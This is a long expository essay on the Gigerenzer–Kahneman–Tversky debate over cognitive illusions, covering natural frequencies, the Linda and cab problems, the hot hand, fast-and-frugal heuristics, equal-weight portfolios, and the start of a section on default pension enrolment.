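In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer made two objections to Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. He argued that people who fail a probability problem can often solve it when the same information is given as counts, and that many supposed errors are errors only by a standard that doesn't fit the task. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he calls such standards "narrow logical norms". The two objections are independent, since the first relies on the Bayesian answer being right and the second is that there isn't always a right answer.

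### Counting cabs

The cab problem gives percentages, so a reader has to do two multiplications and an addition before dividing. The same facts in counts are much easier to use:

Of every 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness calls 12 of them blue. The other 85 are green, and he calls 17 of them blue. How many of the cabs he calls blue really are blue?

The answer is still 12 out of 29, but the reader no longer has to multiply, because the counts already include the results. The reader can also ignore the base rate, since the 12 and the 17 reflect how many cabs of each colour there are.

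Psychologists call such figures natural frequencies, the tallies a person would have after watching cases as they occur. Other counts lack this advantage. If the problem says that the witness is right about 80 of every 100 blue cabs and wrong about 20 of every 100 green ones, the counts no longer reflect how many cabs of each colour there are, so the reader must again multiply by the base rate.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, describe an old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a disease. Eight of the 10 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to work out the patient's chance of having the disease, which is 8 in 103, or a little under 8%. They argue that human minds evolved to learn from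 tallies like these, long before anyone invented percentages. On this view, people's errors on problems stated in percentages don't show that they are incapable of Bayesian reasoning.

### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students solved 15 problems, including the cab problem and a medical one with the doctor's numbers. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students gave Bayesian answers to 16% of the problems stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in counts. When the problems gave only the two figures needed for the final division, the shares were 28% and 50%. So having fewer steps helped students working with probabilities but didn't close the gap.

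The most common mistake in this study was to multiply the base rate by the witness's accuracy and stop there, which gives 12% for the cab. The many students who did this had not neglected the base rate, but they had left out the green cabs that the witness calls blue.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported a larger effect in 1996, using a question that staff and students at Harvard Medical School had done badly on. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about one is ill and about 50 are healthy but test positive, so a person with a positive result has about a 2% chance of being ill. Only 12% of participants found this answer when the question gave probabilities, compared with 72% when it gave counts. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez later objected that the numbers made the problem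 too easy, because someone who divides the one sick person by the 50 false positives also gets 2%.

Other researchers had mixed results when they tried to repeat these findings. Laura Macchi found a large gain in 2000, but Jonathan Evans and colleagues found a small one in the same year, which could have been due to chance. Steven Sloman and colleagues obtained a smaller gain than Cosmides and Tooby in 2003. Barbey and Sloman, in *Base-rate respect*, put the results side by side in 2007:

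| Study | Bayesian answers with probabilities | Bayesian answers with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | 12% | 72% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 16% | 46% |
| Gigerenzer, testing 48 doctors | 10% | 46% |
| Macchi | 6% | 40% |
| Sloman and colleagues | 20% | 51% |
| Evans and colleagues | 24% | 35% |

In a further experiment by Sloman's group, only 31% solved the problem when it was stated in counts, not reliably more than the 20% who solved it when it was stated in probabilities. Gary Brase and colleagues traced some of the variation to the participants. Paid students at highly selective universities did much better than unpaid students at less selective ones.

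Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 papers with 9,611 participants in a 2017 meta-analysis. Jacobs (2021) reports in *On the Significance of Information* that in the simplest kind of study, 4% of people solve the problem with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. A diagram or other visual aid adds another 22 or 23 percentage points in either format. McDowell and Jacobs found some sign of publication bias, but thought it had, if anything, made their estimates slightly too low. After they adjusted for measurable differences between studies, the results still varied widely.

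Counts help a great deal, but about three-quarters of people still fail. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the gain went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turn the counts back into probabilities and then get lost in the harder calculation. School may have taught them that a probability question needs a probability formula. Gigerenzer's opponents can fairly say that the illusion has not disappeared. But a failure to understand evidence can't fully explain the poor results with percentages, since six times as many people answer correctly when the same evidence is given as counts.

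### Why counts help

Cosmides and Tooby believed that evolution had produced a specialised mental mechanism that reasons well about frequencies but can't work with the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage put more weight on the simpler arithmetic that frequencies allow, though they also appealed to evolution. Sloman and others proposed that counts help because they show how the groups fit inside one another. A reader who sees that 12 of the 29 cabs the witness calls blue are in fact blue knows to divide 12 by 29.

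Girotto and Gonzalez tested these explanations in 2001 with a problem about one person, Pierre, that expressed his probabilities as whole numbers of chances. A person who takes the test has 4 chances out of 100 of being infected. Of these 4 chances, 3 go with a positive result, as do 12 of the 96 chances of not being infected. Just 8% of students solved the problem when asked directly for Pierre's chance of infection after a positive result. When asked first for all his chances of a positive result, and then for how many of these went with an infection, 43% correctly answered 15 and 3. With counts of people instead of chances, 18% answered the direct question correctly and 58% the two-step question.

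People can therefore reason about a single event if the problem shows its parts clearly. But when Girotto and Gonzalez gave counts from separate samples, which didn't fit inside one another, nobody solved the problem. These results are hard to explain if the mind has a device that works on any frequency. Gigerenzer and his colleagues answer that Pierre's chances have the same structure as natural frequencies, so their arithmetic argument predicts the improvement too. They are right, which leaves little difference between their account and Sloman's. A 2008 experiment by Brase found that counts of people work better than chances, so frequencies may have some further advantage. But the effects of education and payment suggest that people solve these problems by ordinary deliberate reasoning.

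### Linda as one of many women

Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces errors. In their 1983 paper, they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When other people were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler asked about 100 women who fit Linda's description, and the error rate fell from 91% to 22%.

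Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave their explanation in 1999. They asked people to paraphrase the Linda question, and most took "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "plausible", rather than the mathematical one. The mathematical reading makes Linda's description irrelevant, because the rule about combinations holds whatever she is like. People who assume that the experimenter had a reason for mentioning her politics will look for a reading that makes them relevant. The question "how many?" has only one meaning, so people answer it as the experimenter intended. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because 56% of people still chose the wrong statement when they had to bet on one.

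Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that counts help by giving people a hint. Someone who estimates the numbers of "bank tellers" and "bank tellers who are feminists" in the same list will probably notice that one group contains the other. To remove the hint, they asked students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda and estimate how many belonged to each group on a list. Some students' lists included bank tellers but not feminist bank tellers, and others' included feminist bank tellers but not bank tellers. The estimates for feminist bank tellers were higher than those for bank tellers, an error that students who saw both groups mostly avoided.

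Gigerenzer objected that no student in this experiment had contradicted himself, because each gave only one of the two numbers. Comparing groups can mislead. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another rate 221, and the 9 got the higher rating, presumably because people compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers. But this problem affects vague scales much more than estimates out of 1,000 women, where 50 means the same thing to everyone. Since the experimenters assigned the students at random, the higher estimates for the smaller group are good evidence that people judge by resemblance when nothing reminds them of the rule. In daily life, people usually meet one description at a time, so Kahneman and Tversky's version is more realistic.

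Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They published the results in 2001. The effect appeared in some frequency versions but not in others, depending on the phrasing and on which other groups were listed.

### Whether a single event has a correct probability

The two sides also argued about the meaning of probability in *Psychological Review* in 1996, where Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* appeared with Gigerenzer's reply, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. On the frequentist view, a probability is the proportion of times something happens in a long series of similar cases. A roulette wheel has a probability of stopping on red, but Linda either is a bank teller or isn't. Gigerenzer pointed out that a strict frequentist would say the laws of probability don't apply to Linda, so a ranking of statements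 about her can't violate them.

Gigerenzer had used the same reasoning about overconfidence. In 1991, he, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting gave students general-knowledge questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. The students' average confidence was higher than the share of questions they got right. But when asked how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, they gave estimates that were about correct or even too low. Gigerenzer concluded that confidence in a single answer is different from the frequency of right answers, and that a gap between the two does not violate the laws of probability.

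Kahneman and Tversky answered that people talk about the chances of single events all the time and understand one another. They argued that if no such statement can be wrong, no one can object to even the most absurd ones. They added that many of their findings concerned frequencies. For example, people were estimating counts when they expected more seven-letter words to end in *-ing* than to have *n* in the sixth place.

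Gigerenzer denied that he rejected all norms, but he wanted researchers to show that a norm fits the content of a problem before they call an answer wrong. In the study of engineers and lawyers, the base rate matters only if somebody drew the personality sketches at random, and Kahneman and Tversky had invented them. In 1988, Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let people draw the sketches from an urn themselves, and their answers came closer to Bayes' rule.

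Some judgments are mistakes whatever probability means. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller and another pays $10 if she is a feminist bank teller. The first ticket wins whenever the second does, so anyone who prefers the second has made a mistake. A person who says "90% sure" a hundred times and is right 75 times has also made a mistake, even if probability applies only to a series of events, because the hundred answers form a series.

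The correct probability for a single event is harder to settle, because it depends on the group with which the event is compared. The cab in the accident belonged to the city's cabs, but also to the cabs that drive at night and to those that use that street, and the share of blue cabs may differ in each group. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised Jonathan Koehler's review of the subject on a related point. He thought it paid too little attention to the difference between cases where a person must take the base rate as their probability and cases where they merely may. So Gigerenzer's objection fails for Linda, where the error lies in the relation between two answers, but has some force for the cab, where the experimenters expected one particular number.

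### When the wording is a clue

Bayesian rationality also requires people to make the same choice however someone describes the options. Gigerenzer rejects this as a general rule because descriptions often carry information. In an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, a participant sees a full glass of water and an empty one, and pours half the water from the full glass into the empty one. The participant then has to put "the half-empty glass" at the edge of the table. Most people choose the glass that used to be full. The two glasses now hold the same amount, but people understand that the phrase refers to what was there before.

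Gigerenzer applies this to a medical example. A doctor can say that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead, and more patients accept the operation when they hear the first version. Thaler and Sunstein treat this difference as a mistake, since both sentences give the same fact. But a sensible patient also needs to know how many would survive without the operation, which neither sentence states. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that between 80% and 94% of people chose the "alive" wording when survival was lower without surgery, and fewer did when survival was higher without it. A patient who hears "90% are alive" can therefore reasonably guess that the operation helps.

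The argument that wording gives people information is a good defence of patients who have to guess. It works less well for the 1979 problems in which people started with 1,000 or 2,000 and chose between the same final amounts. Those problems stated every sum and probability, so the wording had no missing information to supply.

### The hot hand

The clearest case of a wrong norm, which neither side mentioned in 1996, comes from research on the "hot hand" of basketball players on a scoring run. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky concluded in 1985 that the hot hand is an illusion. Their strongest evidence came from 26 players at Cornell University, who each took 100 shots without opponents. Nearly all of them scored about as often after three hits in a row as after three misses. This test seems right because a coin is as likely to land heads after three heads as after three tails.

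Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found the flaw more than thirty years later, and three coin flips are enough to explain it. Someone flips a coin three times, looks at every flip that comes straight after a head, and writes down the share of these that are heads. The eight possible sequences are equally likely:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
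| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – |
| TTT | 0 | – |

Six of the sequences give a share, and these shares average 2.5/6, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Across the whole table, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average of the shares is below half because it counts every sequence equally, regardless of how many flips follow a head in it. The two heads that follow heads in HHH therefore count for no more than the one in THH. The four heads that follow heads fall in only three sequences, while the four tails that follow heads are spread over four.

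Gilovich and his colleagues calculated a share of hits for each player, so each player's 100 shots were like one row of the table. Over 100 shots, a player who always has an even chance of scoring will, on average, show about 46% hits after three hits and 54% after three misses. In their 1985 study, they should therefore have expected players without a hot hand to do about eight percentage points worse after a run of hits, and equal shares were evidence that the hot hand exists. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reports that after Miller and Sanjurjo's correction the players' advantage after a run of hits was 11 percentage points, about the gap between the average and the best three-point shooter in the NBA. He also notes that Thaler and Sunstein had treated basketball fans' disbelief as a sign of how powerful the illusion was.

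The correction removes the main evidence that players and coaches were imagining the hot hand, but it doesn't show that they judge its size correctly. Gilovich and his colleagues had also asked fans about a player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans thought he would make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. That 19-point difference after a single shot looks exaggerated even beside the corrected figure, which compares shots after three straight hits with shots after three straight misses. The correction also doesn't support belief in hot streaks in games of pure chance, such as roulette.

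Gigerenzer uses similar arithmetic to defend most people's belief that heads, heads, heads, tails is a likelier string of coin flips than four heads. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing the mixed string at least once is about 75%, and the chance of seeing four heads in a row is about 48%. The two strings appear equally often on average, but strings of four heads can overlap, so five heads in a row contain two of them. A person who has watched many short series of flips could reasonably think that the mixed string turns up more often.

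But Kahneman and Tversky's best-known question of this kind, from 1972, asked about the complete birth order in families with six children. If boys and girls are equally likely, every order is too. The defence doesn't cover that question, and Gigerenzer agrees that it doesn't cover the gambler's fallacy either.

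## 1996–2011: Fast-and-frugal heuristics and ecological rationality

Gigerenzer's objections to the probability experiments had mostly concerned the questions other researchers asked. In the mid-1990s he and his colleagues, first in Munich and later in Berlin, began to defend their own claim that people make many decisions with very simple rules, and that in suitable surroundings these rules are as accurate as methods that use far more information, or more accurate. They called the fit between a rule and its surroundings ecological rationality, and traced the idea to Simon's scissors.

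A baseball player running to catch a high ball seems to use such a rule. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) say that he fixes his eyes on the ball and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. This brings him to where the ball lands, and he can ignore its speed, its spin and the wind. The gaze rule does not tell him the landing spot before he starts running, as solving the equations of flight would, though Friedman could still say that he runs as if he had solved them.

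### The recognition heuristic

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) introduced their research programme with its simplest rule, the recognition heuristic. Under this rule, a person choosing between two things who has heard of only one of them chooses that one. For example, someone who recognises only one of two German cities judges it to have more inhabitants. This works because people hear more about large cities than small ones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked 26 students in Chicago which of the 83 largest German cities they recognised. The recognised cities were larger than the unrecognised ones in about 80% of comparisons.

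The rule can make a less informed person more accurate. Suppose a student is right in 80% of pairs where she knows one name, in 70% where she knows both and has to rely on other facts, and in 50% where she knows neither and guesses. The 83 cities make 3,403 pairs. If she knows 60 names, she knows one name in 1,380 pairs, both in 1,770 and neither in 253. She will be right in

(0.8 × 1,380 + 0.7 × 1,770 + 0.5 × 253) / 3,403 ≈ 73%

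of them. If she then learns the other 23 names, she can no longer use recognition at all, and her score falls to 70%.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American students judged German cities slightly better than American ones, and that German students did better on American cities. The arithmetic assumes, however, that recognition stays 80% accurate however many names a person learns, and it works only if recognition is a better guide than her other knowledge. Recognition would be a poor guide for a town she had heard of only because of an accident there.

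### Take-the-best and tallying

When a person recognises both cities, she needs other clues, or cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top German league. Take-the-best is a rule for using them:

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Decide: choose the city that has it. If no cue tells the cities apart, guess.

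A person using tallying looks at all the cues in any order, counts how many each city has, and chooses the city with more. Take-the-best ignores most of the cues, while tallying treats them all as equally valuable.

The validity of a cue is the share of its inferences that are correct, counting only pairs in which the cue distinguishes between the two objects. If a cue is right in three comparisons, wrong in one and does not distinguish between the objects in a fifth, its validity is 3/4. The football cue has a validity of 0.87 because the city with a team is larger in 87% of the pairs where only one city has a team. A cue with high validity can still be of little use if it rarely distinguishes between the objects. Being the national capital has a validity of 1 but distinguishes between the cities in only 2% of pairs, while having a university has a validity of 0.71 and does so in 51%.

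In this invented pair of cities, the validities are the real ones from the 1996 study:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Stop on the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

A person using take-the-best looks at the football cue, stops and chooses A. A person who tallies chooses B, by two cues to one.

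A weighted sum may agree with either of them. If the three cues are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, A wins by 4 to 3. With these weights, the sum always gives the same answer as take-the-best, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so later cues can never outweigh the first cue that tells the cities apart. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the last two cues together outweigh the first, and B wins by 4 to 3.

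The example also shows how take-the-best relates to Bayes' rule. Before the person looks at any cue, the odds that A is larger are 1 to 1. The football cue has a likelihood ratio of 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, in favour of A. The other two cues have ratios of 3.5 and 2.4 in favour of B, which multiply to 8.7 if the cues are independent. B is then larger with probability 0.56, so take-the-best picks the less likely city. But the cues may overlap. If cities on the rail line nearly always have universities, the university cue adds almost no evidence, and the odds are about 6.7 to 3.5 in favour of A.

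### The contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would do better than take-the-best, and tested five of them on the German cities. One was multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of known cases. The researchers simulated about 250,000 people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them, and had each one judge all 3,403 pairs. On average, take-the-best and a tally weighted by validity were right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and plain tallying 65.6%. The other two methods, also weighted sums, scored about 62%. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

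This result is weaker than it looks. The two methods that did worse sometimes chose an unrecognised city over a recognised one, and when the researchers made them follow the recognition heuristic, the gap disappeared. Trying cues in random order still gave 64.7%, so most of the success came from recognition and cues that mostly agreed. The comparison also did not test prediction, because the regression used the true populations of all 83 cities, and take-the-best's simulated users knew the true order of the cues.

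In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a better test on 20 sets of real data, which covered topics such as school drop-out rates, house prices and the fertility of fish. They let each method learn from half of the cases and then tested it on the other half:

| Method | Cues used, on average | Right on the cases it learned from | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
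| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they described the study in talks, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Nobody guessed that it would do better. Ward Edwards, who had devised the experiments with bags of chips, was so surprised that he wrote a limerick about it.

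The researchers had turned every measurement into a yes or no, depending on whether it was above or below the median. This discarded information that regression could have used, such as how much larger one house is than another. The amount of data also matters. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, re-analysed the house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but regression predicted better after 100.

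Nick Chater and colleagues reported a similar crossover in 2003, when they compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the German cities. Take-the-best did as well as the other methods or better until they had learned from about 40% of the cities, and worse after that. But the test included the cities the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Henry Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

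### Dividing money equally

The third contest concerned investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return, given each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how the assets' returns move together. The simple alternative is to divide the money equally among the N assets, a rule economists call 1/N.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N, or equal division, with 14 portfolio models, including Markowitz's, on seven sets of market data. None of the models did consistently better than 1/N. The researchers calculated that, for 25 assets, Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N.

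It takes so long because an investor who uses the method on 25 assets has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 measures of variation and 300 relations between pairs of assets. Even one average is hard to estimate. Suppose an asset gains 0.5% a month on average, and a typical month differs from that by 5 percentage points. After ten years, or 120 months, the investor's estimate of the average is typically off by 5/√120, or 0.46 points, almost as much as the average itself. After 3,000 months the typical error is still 0.09 points.

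Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no model beat equal division on every data set, though more models now beat it on some. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the return varies. For portfolios of American industries, Markowitz's method had a ratio of 0.55 with weights chosen in hindsight, but only 0.06 with weights based on the previous ten years, compared with 0.22 for equal division. On one set of 24 assets, though, the same method scored 0.42 and equal division 0.19.

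Most of the assets in these tests were broad portfolios, such as all the shares in an industry, so even an investor who divided the money equally held thousands of different shares. Equal division would be much riskier with a few single shares. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) recommends models between the two extremes, which use how much each asset varies but ignore how the assets move together, because these models need far fewer estimates.

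### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics. Suppose somebody learns from a sample of cases and then predicts a new one. Averaged over all the samples they might have had, their squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

Statistical bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the predictions a method would make from different samples. Variance measures how much those predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of a new case, which no method can remove.

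An example shows how statistical bias and variance trade off. A fund's true average return is 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One forecaster ignores the fund's records and always predicts 5%. Her bias is 1 point and her variance is zero, so her squared error, leaving out noise, is 1. Another predicts the average of the past *n* years' returns. He has no bias, but his variance is 100/*n*. A third takes a weighted average of the two forecasts and gives the past average a weight of *n*/(*n* + 100), which minimizes the expected squared error.

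| Years of records | Always predict 5% | Average of the records | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

For the first hundred years, the forecaster who ignores the evidence is more accurate than the one who relies on it. The same happens with weights on cues. Regression can fit almost any pattern in its sample, including accidental ones, so its weights change a lot from one small sample to the next. Tallying gives every cue the same weight whatever the sample, so its only variance comes from learning whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction.

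Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best.

Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more careful version, in which the person recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and their true weights followed a pattern like 4, 2 and 1, the careful version predicted better, although take-the-best had no statistical bias there. In another artificial environment, where every cue was highly valid, take-the-best predicted better. Nearly all of the difference came from variance in both cases. The 4-2-1 pattern guarantees that take-the-best agrees with the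 weighted sum if the person already knows the right order of cues, but it is a poor guide to how well she will predict when she has to learn the order from a few examples.

According to early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, tallying does well when even the best weights predict only moderately, when there are no more than about ten cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. Specifying such conditions in advance keeps ecological rationality from being circular. The idea would explain nothing if researchers could only say afterwards that a successful rule must have suited its environment.

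### Whether regression was the right opponent

Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein correctly object that regression is not a benchmark of optimality, so a rule that beats it has not beaten optimisation. Regression gives the best fit to the cases already seen, but a Bayesian would not use it without a prior, a starting belief about how large the weights are likely to be. For example, if data on ten houses suggest that fireplaces lower the price, a person should doubt the data. The contests show that people can do well without the complex methods that statisticians often use, but not that a simple rule predicts better than Bayesian rationality.

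The same authors also object that equal division does well by a different mechanism, so its success does not support the case for heuristics such as take-the-best. This objection is much less convincing. DeMiguel and colleagues attribute the failure of the portfolio models to estimation error, which is mostly variance, because the calculated weights change with the months that happen to be in the sample. Equal division has no variance of this kind, and its bias is the difference between equal weights and the best ones. Tallying benefits from the same mechanism. Variance may not fully explain the result for markets, since old returns can become a poor guide as the economy changes. Gelmini and Uberti let the models learn from all the earlier data instead of a fixed number of years, and still found none that systematically beat equal division.

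### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues added the Bayesian model that earlier comparisons lacked. In their first model, a learner knows which way each cue points and starts with a belief, of adjustable strength, that the weights are close to zero. When this belief is extremely weak, the data determine the weights and the model is nearly the same as regression. As the belief grows stronger, the data affect the weights less, and the weights shrink towards zero but also become more equal. Only their relative sizes matter in a choice between two objects, so in the limit of an infinitely strong belief, every cue counts the same, which is tallying.

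The forecasters in the example above follow the same pattern. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts out certain of 5% always predicts 5%, while someone with no starting belief predicts the average of the records. The best mixture of the two comes from starting out expecting 5%, give or take a point.

The researchers tested the model on the same 20 data sets that Czerlinski and her co-authors had used, with samples of 10, 20 and up to 115 pairs. In every data set, a belief of intermediate strength predicted better than both regression and tallying. Regression also predicted better than tallying, because the researchers had supplied the direction of each cue. It had done poorly in earlier comparisons partly because it estimated some of those directions incorrectly.

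Their second model covers take-the-best. The learner starts with a belief that suppresses the relations between cues, and if that belief is infinitely strong, the weight of each cue depends only on its validity. The learner could still add up the weighted cues, so to get take-the-best the researchers had to add an instruction to follow the single strongest cue. When they added a counting rule instead, the same model gave tallying. The Bayesian derivation is therefore complete for tallying but only partial for take-the-best. In the example of cities A and B, a Bayesian who thought the cues were independent would combine all three and choose B.

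These results largely end the conflict between heuristics and Bayes as standards of good prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton had argued that minds would sometimes gain nothing from using more information, even if doing so took no effort. That holds when the alternative is regression, but not when it is Bayesian inference with a suitable prior. However, Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior is suitable. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by testing many to see which predicted best, which someone facing a new problem can't do. In the fund example, a forecaster who gives ten years of records a weight of one half has a squared error of 2.75, compared with 1 for the person who ignored them. A simple rule may be sensible for someone who doesn't know how far to trust a small sample, and under true uncertainty nobody may be able to identify the right prior.

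Parpart and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether the mind uses the simple rules or something closer to the intermediate models. Choices that fit take-the-best could come from a person who weighs every cue but gives the first one most of the weight.

*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) treats some heuristics as approximations to Bayesian inference. Its title refers to approximate Bayesian computation, a method that replaces the calculation of likelihoods with simulation. With Edwards's two bags, a person could imagine drawing twelve chips from each bag many times, keep the imagined draws that resemble the real one, and see which bag most of them came from. If she keeps only draws with exactly eight red chips, she gets Bayes' answer of 0.97. If she keeps every draw with more red chips than blue, she gets 0.96 and has much less to remember. This simpler rule is less accurate in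 other cases. After seven red chips she would still say 0.96, when the right answer is 0.84. In the study, people watched the parts of a device switch on at different times and judged which parts activated others. A model of this kind that only counted simple features of the timing matched their judgments as well as or better than full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics.

### Do people use these rules?

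Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation compared methods and assumed, without testing it, that people use take-the-best. Psychologists soon tested the assumption. Arndt Bröder's experiments with 210 people, published in 2000, ruled out the idea that everyone uses take-the-best all the time. He classed up to 28% of participants as users in one experiment and 53% in another, and more people used it when they had to pay for information.

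Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003) recorded which facts people bought before they chose between two options. Only a third of their participants followed the search, stopping and decision rules of take-the-best throughout. Many kept buying facts after finding one that was enough to decide under take-the-best. These purchase records are stronger evidence than choices alone, because a weighted sum can produce the same choices as take-the-best but doesn't explain why someone stops looking.

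Gigerenzer's side can answer that take-the-best was meant for facts recalled from memory, while these experiments showed the facts on a screen or sold them to participants. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer found in 2003 that people did use simple rules more often when they had to recall the facts, especially if they had learned them as words rather than pictures. So take-the-best describes how some people decide, mainly when information is expensive or hard to retrieve.

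The recognition heuristic has a similar record. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that it predicted between 90% and 100% of individual choices, even after they had taught people facts that pointed the other way. But Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth showed in 2006 that people also use what they know about the thing they recognise. When people judged which of two animal species was more numerous, they were less likely to choose a familiar one if they knew it was endangered.

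### Choosing a rule from the toolbox

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox", which also contains Simon's satisficing, the priority heuristic and the rule of accepting a default. The theory then needs to explain how a person picks the right tool. If she had to work out which rule would be most accurate in her situation, she would need to know a great deal about the environment, and would no longer save effort. If nothing determines her choice, the theory's proponents can explain any behaviour by naming a suitable rule afterwards. Gigerenzer had made the same complaint about representativeness.

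Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn by trial and error which rule to use, becoming more likely to reuse one that has worked well. In their experiments, people who received feedback gradually moved towards whichever rule worked better, including take-the-best where it had the advantage. This theory explains choices that people make often and get quick results from much better than it explains a first choice of pension or medical treatment.

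Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins suggested in 2004 that people may not choose among separate strategies. Instead, people collect evidence until they have enough, and differ in how much they want. Someone who stops at the first piece of evidence behaves like a user of take-the-best, while someone who wants all of it behaves like a user of a weighted sum. Most of their participants stuck to one of these two patterns, and the single model accounted for both groups. The model doesn't explain what determines how much evidence a person wants, so it reduces the selection problem but doesn't solve it.

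Equal division is a good rule that can go wrong in the wrong setting. In 2001, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked university employees how they would invest their retirement savings. Those who could choose between a share fund and a bond fund put 54% in shares on average. Those offered a share fund and a fund that was half shares and half bonds ended up with 73% in shares. People who split their money about evenly took very different risks, depending on the funds they were offered. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang later examined the records of more than half a million American savers and found that most used only three or four funds, however many their employer offered, and tended to divide their contributions evenly among them. Equal division worked well in the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues because the researchers had chosen sensible assets, but in a pension plan the employer chooses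 the options.

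## 2001–2010: Defaults, libertarian paternalism and the first nudge unit

An employer that runs a pension plan decides what happens to employees who never return the enrolment form. In the 1990s, most American employers' plans, known as 401(k) plans, covered only employees who signed up. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that reversed this rule in April 1998. It began to enrol new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund, but they could leave or change the terms at any time.

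Thaler and Sunstein report in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) that participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86%. The company did not assign people to the two systems at random, but those it hired after the change seem unlikely to have cared so much more about pensions than those it hired the year before. The earlier group also had more time to join, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

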